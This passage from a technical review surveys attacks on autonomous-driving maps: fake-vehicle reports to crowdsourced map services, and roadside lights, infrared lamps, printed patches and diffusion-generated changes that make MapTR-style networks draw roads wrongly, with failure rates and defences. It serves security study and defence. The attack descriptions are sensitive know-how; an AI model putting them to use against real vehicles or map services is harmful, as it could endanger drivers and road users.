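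Smaller groups were harder to find. The probability was 0.99 for a group of 100 fakes, 0.95 for 50 and 0.90 for 20. At 0.90, a fake still ranks, on average, above about 1,000 of the 10,000 real users, so a cut-off that spares those users would miss the fake. An attacker may need far fewer than 20 fakes on a quiet road.

The defence makes it expensive to fake large numbers of phones, but a phone that has been near hundreds of others can still send a false report. The defence also requires each phone to keep the same identity over time, which conflicts with the changing pseudonyms that protect drivers' privacy in vehicle communication.

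### Work since the Waze study

Later research has mostly moved to related problems. *PRADA* (2024) examines fake users who request routes they never drive. The navigation service plans for this false demand and may send real drivers along worse routes. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) examines a single vehicle that broadcasts messages to nearby cars under many identities, for example to simulate congestion or overload the cars' computers.

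*A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) comes closer to addressing the problem of quiet roads. It presents a method for detecting fake vehicles by comparing the paths they claim to have driven. According to the paper, earlier methods rely too much on having many vehicles and roadside units. In the paper's experiments, the new method detected 99 percent of attacks in sparse areas. However, it was again designed for a network of communicating vehicles, where messages arrive continuously, whereas a map supplier may get only one report from a car.

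No public test appears to have sent false reports to a commercial HD map service and measured whether the map changed, though companies may have run such tests privately. The Waze results show how an open service fails when it can't verify location, but they don't give a success rate for attacks on an HD map. A carmaker can require signed reports from hardware it installed, so an attacker would have to take over or deceive real cars rather than write a script. A deceived car can upload false data even if its software hasn't been compromised. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies physical attacks on the networks that draw lane maps, and warns that one flawed map uploaded to a shared map can mislead every vehicle that relies on it.

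### Hivemapper's checks and incentives

Hivemapper, the contributor network behind Bee Maps, has published more about its defences than most suppliers. It pays drivers in a digital token to map roads with its dashcams, so it has to deal with people who fake drives for money as well as people who want to damage the map.

Hivemapper's *Map Data Structure and Verification* describes how the network compares observations within small hexagonal map tiles. The software treats observations as valid if several independent devices report similar objects at the same place within the same period. It gives more weight to devices that have different hardware identities, follow routes that do not overlap, and make observations at separate times. Two dashcams in one vehicle count as one source. A new device starts with low trust, and its early contributions may need stronger agreement.

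Under these rules, a thousand copies of one drive would add little weight, which reduces the weakness that Wang and colleagues exploited but doesn't remove it. Hivemapper acknowledges that low-traffic areas may have too little overlapping coverage for agreement, which delays validation or reduces rewards. It argues that this encourages honest contributors to put more devices there. The description doesn't include figures for how many false contributions the checks catch or how many true ones they reject.

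In an undated explanation, Hivemapper also describes a separate location check that uses hotspots of Helium, a wireless network that its users own and operate. Dashcams on the same street should detect some of the same hotspots. In the company's example, two drivers on a San Francisco street share two hotspots and a third shares none, so staff review the third driver's data before it can enter the map. Where Helium has no coverage, the system falls back on satellite positioning and its other sources. The comparison needs earlier honest drives as a reference, so it too is weakest on roads that few contributors use. An attacker who controls a dashcam's software could also falsify the hotspots it reports. Hivemapper's current account of its verification doesn't mention Helium, so the check may no longer be in use.

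How well reputation scores protect against false reports depends on what raises and lowers them. According to an older version of Hivemapper's *Individual Reward Factors*, a driver's score rises or falls with the quality of the camera's mounting position, which affects the clarity of the pictures but is not evidence of the driver's honesty. People who check the map software's detections have a different score, based on the quality of their checks, and clear fraud brings severe penalties. The same document offers higher rewards for areas with less coverage. This fills gaps in the map, but rewards are then highest where other drivers are least likely to contradict a false contribution.

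Even a score based on accuracy can fail if an attacker sends accurate reports first. Under the counting rule of subjective logic with a prior weight of 2, a contributor with 98 confirmed reports has a belief of 0.98. One proven false report lowers it only to 0.97. A supplier can make a false report lower the score far more than a true one raises it, but an honest contributor with a faulty camera would then lose trust just as quickly.

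Attackers working as a group can also vouch for each other. *GOLIATH* (2025), a design for collecting traffic data without a central operator, ignores location records that no other participant has acknowledged and gives participants smaller rewards the more they interact only within their own group. When two participants contradict each other, it penalizes the one with the lower reputation. The design assumes that dishonest participants have lower reputations on average, so an attacker who first builds a good reputation could win a dispute against an honest newcomer. Wijaya and colleagues also describe CrowdRep, which uses reputation and a blockchain to reach agreement on HD map data.

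### Cross-checking between companies

A supplier can look for independent evidence outside its own fleet. The Automotive Edge Computing Consortium's *Enabling Trusted HD Mapping Data Updates in a Multi-organizational Distributed Edge* (2023) describes a trial of this that Toyota and Intel ran that year for the consortium, an industry group. Three vehicles uploaded data about the same area and period to edge servers, which are computers close to the road. Two sent one server data showing an accident and congestion, and the third sent a second server data showing the accident. The servers compared the results through a blockchain, a shared record that several organisations keep, and a fourth vehicle downloaded the updated map from a third server.

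The trial showed that organisations can exchange and compare map data without a central authority. It did not test resistance to false reports, since none of the three vehicles sent false road data, and the results include no error rates. AECC mentions a successful test with invalid information, but only when describing how vehicles log in. The blockchain gives every organisation the same record and makes later changes visible, but it would also store a false accident report permanently.

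The approach could still help against an attacker who has enrolled many fake cars with one company, because another company's fleet would not confirm their reports. This works only if the second fleet drives the same road before the update goes out. The companies also need a rule for disagreements, because when only one fleet reports a closed lane, the other may have passed before the closure or not at all.

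## Physical attacks on models that draw the map while driving

Real cars running genuine software can also send false reports to a shared map if their onboard neural network draws the road wrongly. Three studies since 2025 have deliberately caused such errors with lights, printed patterns or changes in the road's appearance. Whether these attacks succeed depends on how the network turns pictures into lines.

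### From camera pictures to lines

An online map construction model usually has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder extracts features from the pictures taken by several cameras around the car. It then uses each camera's known position and angle to transfer these features to a bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground seen from above. All three studies attack MapTR, a widely used research model. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a version whose grid covers an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide with 200 by 100 cells, each 30 centimetres square.

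HDMapNet, an early model, used a network to label the cells of the grid and conventional code to join them into lines. Later models predict the lines directly, as *PredMapNet* (2026) describes. VectorMapNet first detects the map elements and then generates each line point by point, while MapTR predicts all the points at once.

MapTR's decoder starts with 50 queries. Each query is a list of numbers learned in training that serves as an empty slot for one map element. The decoder fills the slots through a process called attention. It uses each query to calculate how much weight to give each part of the grid, then adds the weighted features to the query. The queries also exchange information with each other, so evidence about the left edge of the road can affect where the network draws the right edge. After several rounds, the decoder turns each query into an element type (lane divider, road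 edge or pedestrian crossing), a confidence score and an ordered list of points, typically 20. Software discards the slots with low confidence.

During training, the software pairs each element in the reference map with the prediction that fits it best and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Elements are stored as lists of points, and a lane line is the same from either end, so listing its points in reverse shouldn't count as an error. *MapNeXt* (2024) explains that MapTR accepts every ordering that keeps the shape. An open line has two such orderings, while a closed outline with 20 points, such as a pedestrian crossing, has 40 because the list can start at any point and run in either direction.

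Researchers count a predicted line as correct if its average distance from the real line is below a threshold. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) describes the standard score, mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres and over the three element types. A line that is 40 centimetres off on average therefore passes all three thresholds, just as a perfect line does.

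### A bias toward symmetrical roads

In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Hu and colleagues first examined the errors these models make without an attack. They took 200 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. In half the scenes, the two road edges matched or mirrored each other, as on a straight road or at a regular crossroads. In the other half, one edge turned away while the opposite edge ran roughly straight, as at a fork or where lanes merge.

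MapTR drew 31 of the 100 asymmetric roads as symmetric and 19 of the 100 symmetric roads as asymmetric. In samples this small, a gap of that size could be due to chance, but only barely. The bias toward symmetry is much clearer in VectorMapNet, which drew 60 asymmetric roads as symmetric and 7 symmetric roads as asymmetric.

Lou and colleagues attribute the bias to the exchange of information between queries. If something hides the start of a turn, the decoder has little direct evidence for the edge that bends away, so it relies more on the elements around it. The most prominent of these is often the straight edge on the opposite side, which the decoder then mirrors, leaving the turn off the map.

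The researchers tested two attacks from the roadside. In the first, a bright light overexposes part of the camera image, and the attacker only needs to see the maps the model produces. The second uses an adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimised by a program to make the network err. Designing the patch requires access to the network's internal values. With each method, the researchers tried either to make a turn appear as a straight road on the map or to make the mapped turn begin too early.

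To measure the effect on driving, the researchers gave MapTR's maps to a conventional path planner. The table shows the number of scenes, out of 100 asymmetric ones, in which the planner failed to reach a goal or planned a path across the real road edge. The researchers allowed random placement as many trial runs of the model as their own method.

| Aim and method | No attack | Random placement | Chosen placement |
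|---|---|---|---|
| Straighten the road, light: goal unreachable | 27 | 34 | 44 |
| Straighten the road, patch: goal unreachable | 27 | 33 | 44 |
| Early turn, light: path crosses road edge | 10 | 22 | 27 |
| Early turn, patch: path crosses road edge | 10 | 11 | 21 |

For early turns, a randomly placed light caused 12 of the 17 additional failures, so most of that effect came from blinding the camera rather than from choosing the light's position. Position mattered more for the other three attacks. The map score is also a poor measure of danger. The early-turn attack with a light lowered MapTR's mAP only from 47.1 to 44.4 but almost tripled the number of scenes with an unsafe path.

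The bias mainly helps an attacker who wants a particular error. When Lou and colleagues optimised patches to make symmetric roads look asymmetric, the average precision for road edges fell only from 60.4 to 59.1. The reverse attack on asymmetric roads lowered it from 48.9 to 39.2. But when they used a light to make the map as wrong as possible, precision dropped by 8.4 points on symmetric roads and 10.3 on asymmetric ones. It is therefore hard to make MapTR draw a symmetric road as asymmetric, but blinding can still cause other errors in its map of a symmetric road.

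Patches that straightened the road also worked against GeMap, a newer model that uses the geometry of map elements. The number of scenes with unreachable goals rose from 19 to 39. A version of GeMap that also receives lidar data did better, but the count still rose from 15 to 26, even though the patch affected only the cameras. The researchers also attacked VAD, a network that plans a path directly from camera images and draws a map along the way. The average error of its planned path over the next three seconds rose from 0.77 metres to about 3.7 metres.

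Outdoors, the researchers tested eight asymmetric scenes with and without interference. Without it, MapTR drew seven of them correctly. It drew all eight as straight roads with the light, and seven with the patch. Early turns were harder to produce: the light succeeded three times and the patch twice. At night the patch was almost invisible and stopped working, but the light could still make MapTR draw a straight road. The test vehicle supplied pictures for MapTR but did not drive by the resulting maps, so these trials confirm the mapping errors but not the crashes or blocked routes.

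The attack's effect also fades once the car passes the light or patch. A planner that compares successive maps might detect that the turn has reappeared, though perhaps too late for the car to take it smoothly.

### Causes and retraining

Lou and colleagues identify three causes. The first is that asymmetric roads are uncommon in the training data, making up 2,471 of 10,305 usable frames (24 percent). The second is the exchange of information between queries. The third is the output format, which lets the 20 points move freely, so a curve can easily become a straight line. They tested a remedy only for the first cause. They support the other two by reasoning from the network's design, without building a version that lacks these features.

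They also measured MapTR's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much the output varied. The uncertainty was 0.178 when MapTR wrongly drew an asymmetric road as symmetric, but 0.464 when it drew an asymmetric road. A filter that rejects uncertain drawings would therefore tend to accept the incorrect straight roads and reject forks.

As a defence, the researchers trained MapTR for ten further rounds on the 2,471 asymmetric frames. On clean pictures of asymmetric roads, its mAP rose from 47.1 to 52.5. When a light made the model map the road as straight, unreachable goals fell from 44 scenes to 33, still more than the original model's 27 without an attack. With a patch, they fell only from 44 to 41. In the comparison for early turns, unsafe paths fell from 26 scenes to 21 with a light but rose from 17 to 18 with a patch.

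Lou and colleagues don't compare the retrained model with one given ten more rounds of training on ordinary frames, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training itself. They also report the retrained model's results only for asymmetric roads, so a carmaker would need to check whether the model now wrongly predicts turns on straight roads.

Independent work by Hubbertz and colleagues supports the idea that unbalanced training data weakens these models. They found that about 80 percent of the nuScenes validation samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. When they separated the training and test areas, the mAP of MapTRv2, MapTR's successor, fell from 61 to between 25 and 29. Removing near-duplicate road shapes from the training set improved the model's performance up to a point, whereas removing the same number of samples at random never did. They balanced road shapes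 in general and didn't study symmetry or attacks.

The overlap also affects how to interpret the attack results. Lou and colleagues chose their scenes from the ordinary nuScenes validation set, so MapTR's training data probably included most of those places. MapTR may draw an unfamiliar fork less accurately even without an attack.

### When the opposite edge preserves the turn

The exchange between queries can also defeat an attack. Hu and colleagues, who include several of the researchers who discovered the symmetry bias, noticed that when a single light failed to remove a turn, another road edge that showed the curve often remained visible. At a fork, for example, the side road has two curved edges. If the light hides one, the decoder can reconstruct it from the other. Moving the light doesn't help the attacker, because one light can't hide both edges.

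TwinIR therefore uses up to two near-infrared lights, which people can hardly see but many camera sensors detect. The first disturbs the edge that the attacker wants to change, and the second disturbs the edge that would reveal the first edge's true shape. The attack leaves other edges visible if they support the false map, such as the straight edge opposite a fork.

The second light made all three tested models perform worse on the same 100 asymmetric scenes. The figures are the number of scenes in which the planner failed.

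| Model | Unreachable goal: no attack, one light, two lights | Unsafe path: no attack, one light, two lights |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 27, 44, 55 | 10, 27, 30 |
| MGMap | 26, 40, 51 | 13, 26, 32 |
| DAMap | 26, 41, 53 | 14, 25, 33 |

The higher failure rates do not by themselves prove the explanation, because a second light anywhere would also hide more of the picture. Hu and colleagues report no comparison with a second light in a random place. Their best support for the explanation comes from attacks meant to straighten the road, where adding a second light lowered mAP by 1.2 to 2.2 points, depending on the model, and adding three more lowered it by only another 0.6 to 0.7 points in total. This fits the idea that two edges supply most of the useful evidence, although any attack might bring diminishing returns.

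In the outdoor test, the infrared light produced both kinds of map error, but the researchers show examples rather than a success rate. They kept the vehicle in one position for each comparison, and no model ran on board. The cameras also had no infrared-blocking filter, which would have reduced the light they registered, so the result can't be applied directly to production cars.

Lidar and other inputs could supply the missing road shape when cameras fail. *ReSMap* (2026) adds satellite images to the model's input and tests whether they help when cameras drop out. However, a missing image is easier to handle than a misleading one, because the software can detect that the camera has failed.

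### Errors from natural-looking changes

A light or a patch leaves unusual traces in the picture, which a defender can try to remove. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, looked for changes without such traces, such as shadows or a wet road. Their method, MIRAGE, converts real camera pictures into a compressed description, makes small changes to it, and generates new pictures from the result with a diffusion model, a network that learns to create realistic pictures by gradually removing noise. At each step, MIRAGE uses MapTR's internal values to find changes that make the map worse. The true road layout stays fixed as an input, and a second model that compares pictures with text steers the changes toward descriptions such as "a wet road surface".

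Wang and colleagues tested MIRAGE on two goals, removing road edges and adding false ones, with 100 nuScenes scenes for each. They compared it with direct changes to individual pixels, which an attacker could hardly make on a real road, and with a roadside patch like that of Lou and colleagues. In the removal test, MIRAGE removed 58 percent of the detected edges, the pixel changes 72 percent and the patch 19 percent. With MIRAGE, the planned path in 52 percent of scenes crossed an edge that MapTR had drawn from the clean pictures. In the other test, MIRAGE added about 1.9 false edges per scene, and the planner stopped early or made a large detour in 33 percent of scenes. The pixel changes removed edges instead of adding them, and the patch had almost no effect.

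The comparison with the patch is not quite fair, because the patch's original designers wanted to bend one road edge, not erase as many as possible. The claim that MIRAGE corrupted 96 percent of planned paths also needs care, because it counts any increase in the planner's cost, however small, as corruption. The patch scores 95 percent on the same measure.

A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours, restored 81 percent of the edges that the pixel changes had removed but only 36 percent of those removed by MIRAGE. A defence that uses another diffusion model to clean the pictures restored 33 percent, but it eliminated about three quarters of the false edges. Noise filters therefore leave much of MIRAGE's effect in place, because there is little noise to remove.

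It is less certain that the pictures show something that could exist on a road. Two AI models rated 80 and 84 percent of them as realistic, compared with at least 96 percent of the original pictures, but no people rated them. MIRAGE also doesn't force a shadow to line up where two cameras see the same piece of road. The researchers drew rough copies of two MIRAGE patterns in chalk on a closed road. MapTR stopped drawing the centre line with one pattern, and drew a nonexistent pedestrian crossing and a fragment of a false edge with the other. The researchers didn't test arbitrary chalk marks for comparison, so the trial doesn't show how much the particular patterns mattered.

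MapTR makes similar errors on unmodified pictures, so a car can report a false road layout even if nobody has attacked it. Wang and colleagues found that MapTR missed at least one road edge or lane divider in 97.5 percent of 6,008 samples, though most of these errors were minor. In selected groups of the worst samples, up to 28 percent of planned paths left the road. Lou and colleagues saw MapTR draw a straight road because a passing vehicle briefly hid a turn.

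### How the error could reach a shared map

If the car uploads a map containing such an error, signatures and attestation won't reveal it, so the supplier has to compare the map with other cars' reports. But cars in the same fleet may run the same network and may all misread the same fork in the road. The evidence covers the first step and parts of the later ones, but no study has followed such an error from the roadside to another company's vehicle.

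| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A real car's pictures produce a wrong map | Outdoor tests in all three studies | Demonstrated on research models |
| Other cars make the same error there | Attacks designed for MapTR also affected VectorMapNet in dataset tests | Inferred for repeated drives |
| The cars upload the wrong drawing | Crowdsourced maps use such observations | Inferred; a carmaker may filter it first |
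| The supplier publishes it | Aggregation accepts reports that agree | Inferred |
| Other vehicles drive by it | Planners failed when given a car's own wrong map | Inferred for a downloaded map |

The second step determines how much protection additional reports give. Suppose that 15 cars report a fork and that each has a 31 percent chance of drawing it as a straight road, the rate at which MapTR did so without an attack. If the errors are independent, a majority of the cars will be wrong about 6 percent of the time. If the shape of the fork causes the error and every car runs the same network, all 15 will be wrong at 31 percent of forks, and adding more cars won't change that. Real fleets probably lie between these extremes, but none of the three studies measured how often repeated drives past one place produce the same mistake.

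The errors could differ for several reasons. Cars approach in different lanes and at different times of day, and a parked lorry that hides the turn from one driver may be gone an hour later. The effect of a roadside light fades as the car passes, so a supplier that combines all the pictures from a drive may recover the turn from the later ones. Networks also respond differently to the same attack. In the transfer test by Lou and colleagues, patches designed for MapTR increased the number of scenes with unreachable goals for VectorMapNet from 58 to 73, but the early-turn attacks did not increase unsafe paths. A patch or mark that stays in place for weeks would be more dangerous to a shared map than a light that works for a few minutes, because more cars would pass it.

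A supplier that measures independence only by device, route and time would count 15 cars with the same network as 15 independent sources. It could instead record the network version with each report and require at least one confirmation from a different model or from a survey vehicle. Drives from the opposite direction would also help, since their cameras view the fork from another side, but on a quiet road the supplier may wait a long time for one.

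## What learned models do when the supplied map is wrong

A stored map can help a network draw a fork in the road that its cameras can't see clearly. When the map is missing or wrong, some research models lose most of their accuracy and others lose little. Much of the difference comes from the maps developers train them on.

### Three ways to feed a map to a network

Developers can add a stored map to the bird's-eye grid of camera features or to the decoder. The decoder uses that grid to fill its queries, which are slots for map elements.

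One method draws the map's lines onto a grid with the same layout as the camera features, then stacks that grid on the features as extra channels. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with HD maps and with the model's own earlier predictions of the road. A convolution, which mixes the values of neighbouring cells across all channels, then combines the map with the camera features. The model also uses the drawn map to set its starting queries.

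Another method encodes each map line as a list of numbers and lets the decoder attend to these lists. Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NavMapFusion*, do this with road lines from OpenStreetMap, a public SD map that volunteers edit. The decoder calculates

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q holds the queries, K and V are two sets of numbers computed from the encoded map lines, and d is the length of each query. The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each line. The softmax function converts these matches into weights that add up to 1, and the decoder adds the weighted V to the queries. It then attends to the camera features in a similar way, so the cameras can correct what the map suggested.

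A third method turns the map elements into starting queries. *Mind the map!* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents MapEX, a model that uses 20 evenly spaced points on each stored line and makes a query from each point. The first two numbers in each query are the point's coordinates, the next three mark the type of element, and the rest are zeros. Ordinary learned queries fill the remaining slots. The decoder therefore starts from the stored map and adjusts it to fit the camera features.

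Sun and colleagues found that the network didn't reliably learn to use these queries. When they supplied perfectly accurate road edges, two of three training runs still scored below 80 on them. They then changed the training so that the software pairs each stored element with its true counterpart in advance if the two are less than a metre apart on average. The road-edge score rose to 99.9.

### Why accurate maps teach a network to copy

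If the map supplied in training is a copy of the reference map that the network has to reproduce, the network can succeed almost completely by copying its input, which leaves it little to learn from the cameras.

As a simplified case, suppose the network could only average the camera's and the map's positions for a lane line, giving more weight to the one with the smaller expected error, as a Kalman filter does. If the two errors are equal, the map gets a weight of 0.5. If the map is perfect, it gets a weight of 1 and the network ignores the camera, however accurate the camera is.

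A network can learn a more flexible rule than copying the map, such as following it where it roughly agrees with the cameras and disregarding it elsewhere. To learn this, it needs training examples in which the two conflict and the cameras are right. A training set with only accurate maps has no such examples, so training doesn't penalize the network for following a false map against clear camera evidence. Tests with accurate maps don't reveal the problem either, because a network that copies the map scores well on them.

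### Measured effects of missing and false maps

*D2HDMap* (Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with different stored maps. The HD map contained the same lane dividers, road edges and crossings that the model had to draw. A simpler map contained only drivelines, the invisible centrelines that cars follow. The table gives mAP with the map and after its removal, on nuScenes and on Argoverse 2, a dataset of drives in six American cities. For both datasets, the test areas were separate from the training areas.

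| Stored map | nuScenes: with map, without | Argoverse 2: with map, without |
|---|---|---|
| HD map | 80.7, 38.4 | 96.2, 58.4 |
| HD map and drivelines | 87.6, 39.1 | 95.4, 54.1 |
| Drivelines only | 44.8, 37.8 | 65.7, 55.5 |

On Argoverse 2, the driveline model lost 10.2 points when the map was removed, while the other two models lost 37.8 and 41.3. The paper's conclusion gives much smaller losses for the same dataset (1.6, 7.1 and 8.2 points), which don't match its results table. The driveline model loses the least in both sets of figures.

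Shon and colleagues attribute the large losses to shortcut learning, in which a model memorises the answer instead of learning to work it out. But all three models scored about the same without a map, so the HD-map models could still use their cameras about as well as the driveline model. They lost more because the map had supplied more of the answer. The test doesn't show what a model does when the map is present but wrong.

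Peng and colleagues measured a more severe failure in a version of their model that always received a map in training. It scored 82.9 with a map and 16.6 without one. Some of this drop may have occurred because the network had never processed an empty map.

NavMapFusion tests false maps more directly. When Monninger and colleagues randomly removed more than 70 percent of the map lines, the model scored below the reference level for no map, possibly because it had learned to treat a missing line as evidence that there was no road. When they gave it a map from a different scene in the dataset, its mAP fell from 26.6 to 17.8, below the 22.4 of MapDiffusion, the camera-only model on which it is based. Maps from random positions, some far from any road, lowered the score only to 20.1, so a realistic map of the wrong place misled the model more than one that was often implausible.

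Monninger and colleagues also present a night scene as a sign of over-reliance on the map, because the model left out a side road that was missing from the map. But MapDiffusion, which had no map, missed the same road, so the cameras may have captured too little detail in the dark.

The map helps more at greater distances, and a false map is probably more dangerous there too. NavMapFusion did no better than MapDiffusion in an area 60 metres long centred on the car. It did 19 percent better when the area was 100 metres long and 57 percent better at 150 metres, where the cameras provide little evidence. A false line far ahead may therefore go uncorrected until the car gets closer.

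The same trade-off applies to stored satellite images. With every camera blacked out, *ReSMap* still scored 40.1, compared with 47.3 normally. This makes it useful when cameras fail, but a model that can draw a road from a stored image alone could also draw a false road from a false image. In each grid cell, the model weights the camera and satellite features by the confidence of the corresponding part of the network. The average confidences in the paper give the satellite image a weight of about 40 percent normally and 62 percent when the cameras are black. These weights don't depend on whether the two sources agree, so a clear but outdated image could get a high weight. In tests that misplaced the satellite image in a fifth of samples, the score fell by 5.5 to 8.9 percent.

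### Training with missing and false maps

Developers can reduce a network's over-reliance on the map with map dropout, which removes the whole map or some of its lines from a random share of the training examples. The network then has to draw the missing parts from the camera images. Developers can also add noise by moving lines or supplying the map of another place, so that copying the map gives the wrong answer.

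Both methods can lower the score when the map is correct, because the network learns to rely on it less. Monninger and colleagues replaced a tenth of their training maps with maps of other scenes. The resulting model scored 24.0 instead of 17.8 when every test map was wrong, and 24.7 instead of 26.6 when the maps were correct. Dropping 10 percent of the map lines in training barely lowered the score with correct maps and made the model more tolerant of incomplete ones.

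Peng and colleagues trained their main model with no earlier information in half the examples, only the model's own earlier drawings in 30 percent, and both those drawings and a stored map in the other 20 percent. They also displaced about half of the lines in each map by up to 6 metres. The model scored 80.9 with a map containing such errors and 74.0 without a map. Compared with a version that always received a map in training, it scored 2 points lower when given the map and more than 57 points higher when the map was missing.

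When Peng and colleagues raised the share of training examples without earlier information from 30 to 70 percent, the score with a map fell from 82.7 to 78.0. The score without a map was highest at 50 percent, so withholding that information more often doesn't always help, even for a vehicle that is expected to lose its map.

They then tested the main model on several kinds of map error, most of which it had not encountered in training.

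| Change to the stored map | In training? | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.6 |
| Some lines displaced separately by up to 3, 6 or 9 metres | Yes, up to 6 metres | 81.9, 80.9, 80.3 |
| Up to ten false lines added | No | 85.2 |
| Up to ten lines removed | No | 82.5 |
| Whole map displaced by up to 3, 6 or 9 metres | No | 77.0, 75.7, 74.6 |
| Whole map rotated by up to 15 degrees | No | 77.0 |
| Whole map enlarged or shrunk by up to 20 percent | No | 77.0 |
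| Map removed | Yes | 74.0 |

In every test, the model did at least as well with the faulty map as with no map. The most harmful changes moved all the lines together, which has the same effect as an error in the vehicle's position. Moving the lines separately leaves some in the right place and distorts the road in ways a network may learn to recognise.

Peng and colleagues also mirrored the map of a whole drive to produce a realistic but false layout. In the example they show, the model followed the true road rather than the mirrored map. They give no score for this test and describe the mirrored map as an artificial substitute, used because no public benchmark pairs camera recordings with real outdated maps.

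The main results also come from the ordinary nuScenes split, where many test roads appear in the training data. The model scored 74.0 on that split without a map, whereas Shon and colleagues report that it scored 38.4 on unfamiliar roads. Having trained on many of the test roads may have helped the model override false maps, so the results could be worse in a new city.

MapEX also did well with altered maps, but under easier conditions, because it was trained on the same kind of error used in the test. Sun and colleagues deleted half of the lane dividers and crossings, added some false crossings and slightly warped the map. The model scored 85.9 with these maps, compared with 61.4 for cameras alone and 73.3 for the altered map alone. The result shows that a network can learn to correct a type of error it saw in training, but doesn't show whether it can handle other types.

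Training can also make a model rely more on its map. Monninger and colleagues did this in the final version of NavMapFusion by blanking out the camera features in 30 percent of training examples, which raised its mAP from 26.6 to 27.2. Their robustness tests start from 26.6, the score without this step, so they appear not to cover the final version, which may be easier to mislead with a wrong map.

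### Random errors and errors chosen by an attacker

These studies of stored maps test random displacements, missing lines, wrong locations or fixed distortions, but none tests an error chosen to cause the most harm. An attacker who can make the same changes can do at least as much damage as the tests show, and probably more by choosing the place, direction and size of the error.

The training noise that Peng and colleagues use shows how rarely random errors resemble a deliberate one. Suppose an attacker wants to shift a lane to the left by between 0.5 and 1 metre, which means moving both of its lines together. In the training maps, each line has about a one in two chance of being displaced. If the displacement is sideways and evenly spread between −6 and 6 metres, the chance that a given line moves by the required amount is

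1/2 × 0.5/12 = 1/48.

The chance that both lines do so independently is (1/48)², or about 1 in 2,300. The network may still handle such a shift correctly, but it sees few examples of one in training.

Small shifts in the map may be the hardest to reject. A network that has learned to disregard a map line 3 metres from the line the camera detects may still accept one 60 centimetres away, because a camera, or a map that nobody has tampered with, can be wrong by that much. An attacker with access to the network's internal values could in principle search for the most damaging change that still looks plausible, much as researchers do for adversarial patches.

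The average score can hide this risk, as it did in the roadside attacks. Adding up to ten false lines lowered the mAP of Peng and colleagues' model by only 0.4 points, but that figure doesn't show whether any of the false lines appeared across a lane in the map the model produced. A developer would need to search for the worst error at each location and record whether the planned path becomes unsafe. Checking the supplied map against the vehicle's own sensor data before using it could limit how large an error reaches the network.

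### How a false map changes the planned path

The tests of stored maps examine only the road layout that the network produces. *Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks* (Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025), a work in progress, studies a later step by changing the lane map given directly to the planner. It tests Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of a junction in Tokyo. Autoware's standard planner is conventional code, so the results show how that kind of planner uses a false map, not how a neural network does.

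The researchers widened a 57-metre section of lane in the map from 3.0 metres to between 3.5 and 5.0 metres. They measured how far the path moved using the Fréchet distance, which is the largest gap between the new and original paths when they are matched in order from start to finish.

| Mapped lane width | Change in planned path | Change in driven path |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.60 m |
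| 4.0 m | 0.76 m | 0.84 m |
| 4.5 m | 1.03 m | 1.10 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.27 m | Car stopped before its goal |

Each extra half metre of mapped width moved the planned path by about a quarter of a metre, as expected if the planner aims for the middle of a lane that has grown on one side. The simulated car is 1.895 metres wide, which leaves about 55 centimetres on each side in the real lane, so a sideways shift of a metre would take it well over the line. Sato and colleagues used a limit of half a metre for the shift. When they measured it at five fixed points along the lane, the planned path exceeded that limit only at mapped widths above 4.0 metres.

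At 5.0 metres, the abrupt change in width produced a path the car could not complete. Sato and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to widen the lane gradually to steer the car to a particular place. They then extended the mapped lane into the opposing lane and added a false centreline, which the car followed closely.

The researchers tested only one junction, and they note that cameras, radar and lidar might compensate for some map errors in a real vehicle. They expect the danger to be greater in snow or where markings have faded, because the vehicle then depends more on its map. The results also do not show how often a false stored map would pass through a learned mapping model and reach the planner. The model might use its camera images to correct the lane, or it might smooth the false lane and make it easier for the planner to follow.

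### Altered roads and the prediction of other vehicles

Earlier research on altered maps studied networks that predict where other cars will go, using each car's recent movement and the lane map. A benchmark called scene-attack alters recorded scenes by adding a bend, a double bend or a series of ripples to the road ahead of the car. The road behind the car and the car's past movement stay unchanged. The benchmark also bends the car's correct future path to match the new road, and slows the car if the curve would be too sharp for its speed.

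Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) report in *Stay on Track* that the benchmark's designers could modify 60 percent of the scenes so that prediction methods failed. Many of the predicted paths continued almost straight ahead and left the road. On unaltered scenes from Argoverse, the predecessor of Argoverse 2, the well-known prediction network LaneGCN gave off-road paths a total probability of only 0.7 percent.

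These networks failed because they relied too little on the map, whereas a map-drawing model can fail by relying on it too much. In most recorded scenes, a car's recent movement predicts its next three seconds well, so a prediction network can score well in training without learning much from the lanes. The benchmark therefore tests how well the networks handle unfamiliar roads. It doesn't simulate a forged map, because the correct path follows the altered road.

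Hallgarten and colleagues changed the coordinates to make the networks use the lanes. Their software describes each position by its distance along a lane's centreline and its sideways distance from that line, a system called a Frenet frame. In these coordinates, a car that follows its lane through a bend appears to go straight. The network makes a separate set of predictions for each lane the car could take, and the software converts them back into ordinary positions. This change reduced off-road predictions in the altered scenes by more than 90 percent.

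The change made LaneGCN less accurate on ordinary roads. The average error of the best of its six predicted paths rose from 0.645 to 0.737 metres. Allowing more paths at junctions reduced the error to 0.704 metres. Hallgarten and colleagues say that their method does not sacrifice average performance, but this claim fits the results for their second network, MultiPath++, better than those for LaneGCN. The error for MultiPath++ was 0.772 metres before the change and 0.767 metres afterwards with the extra paths.

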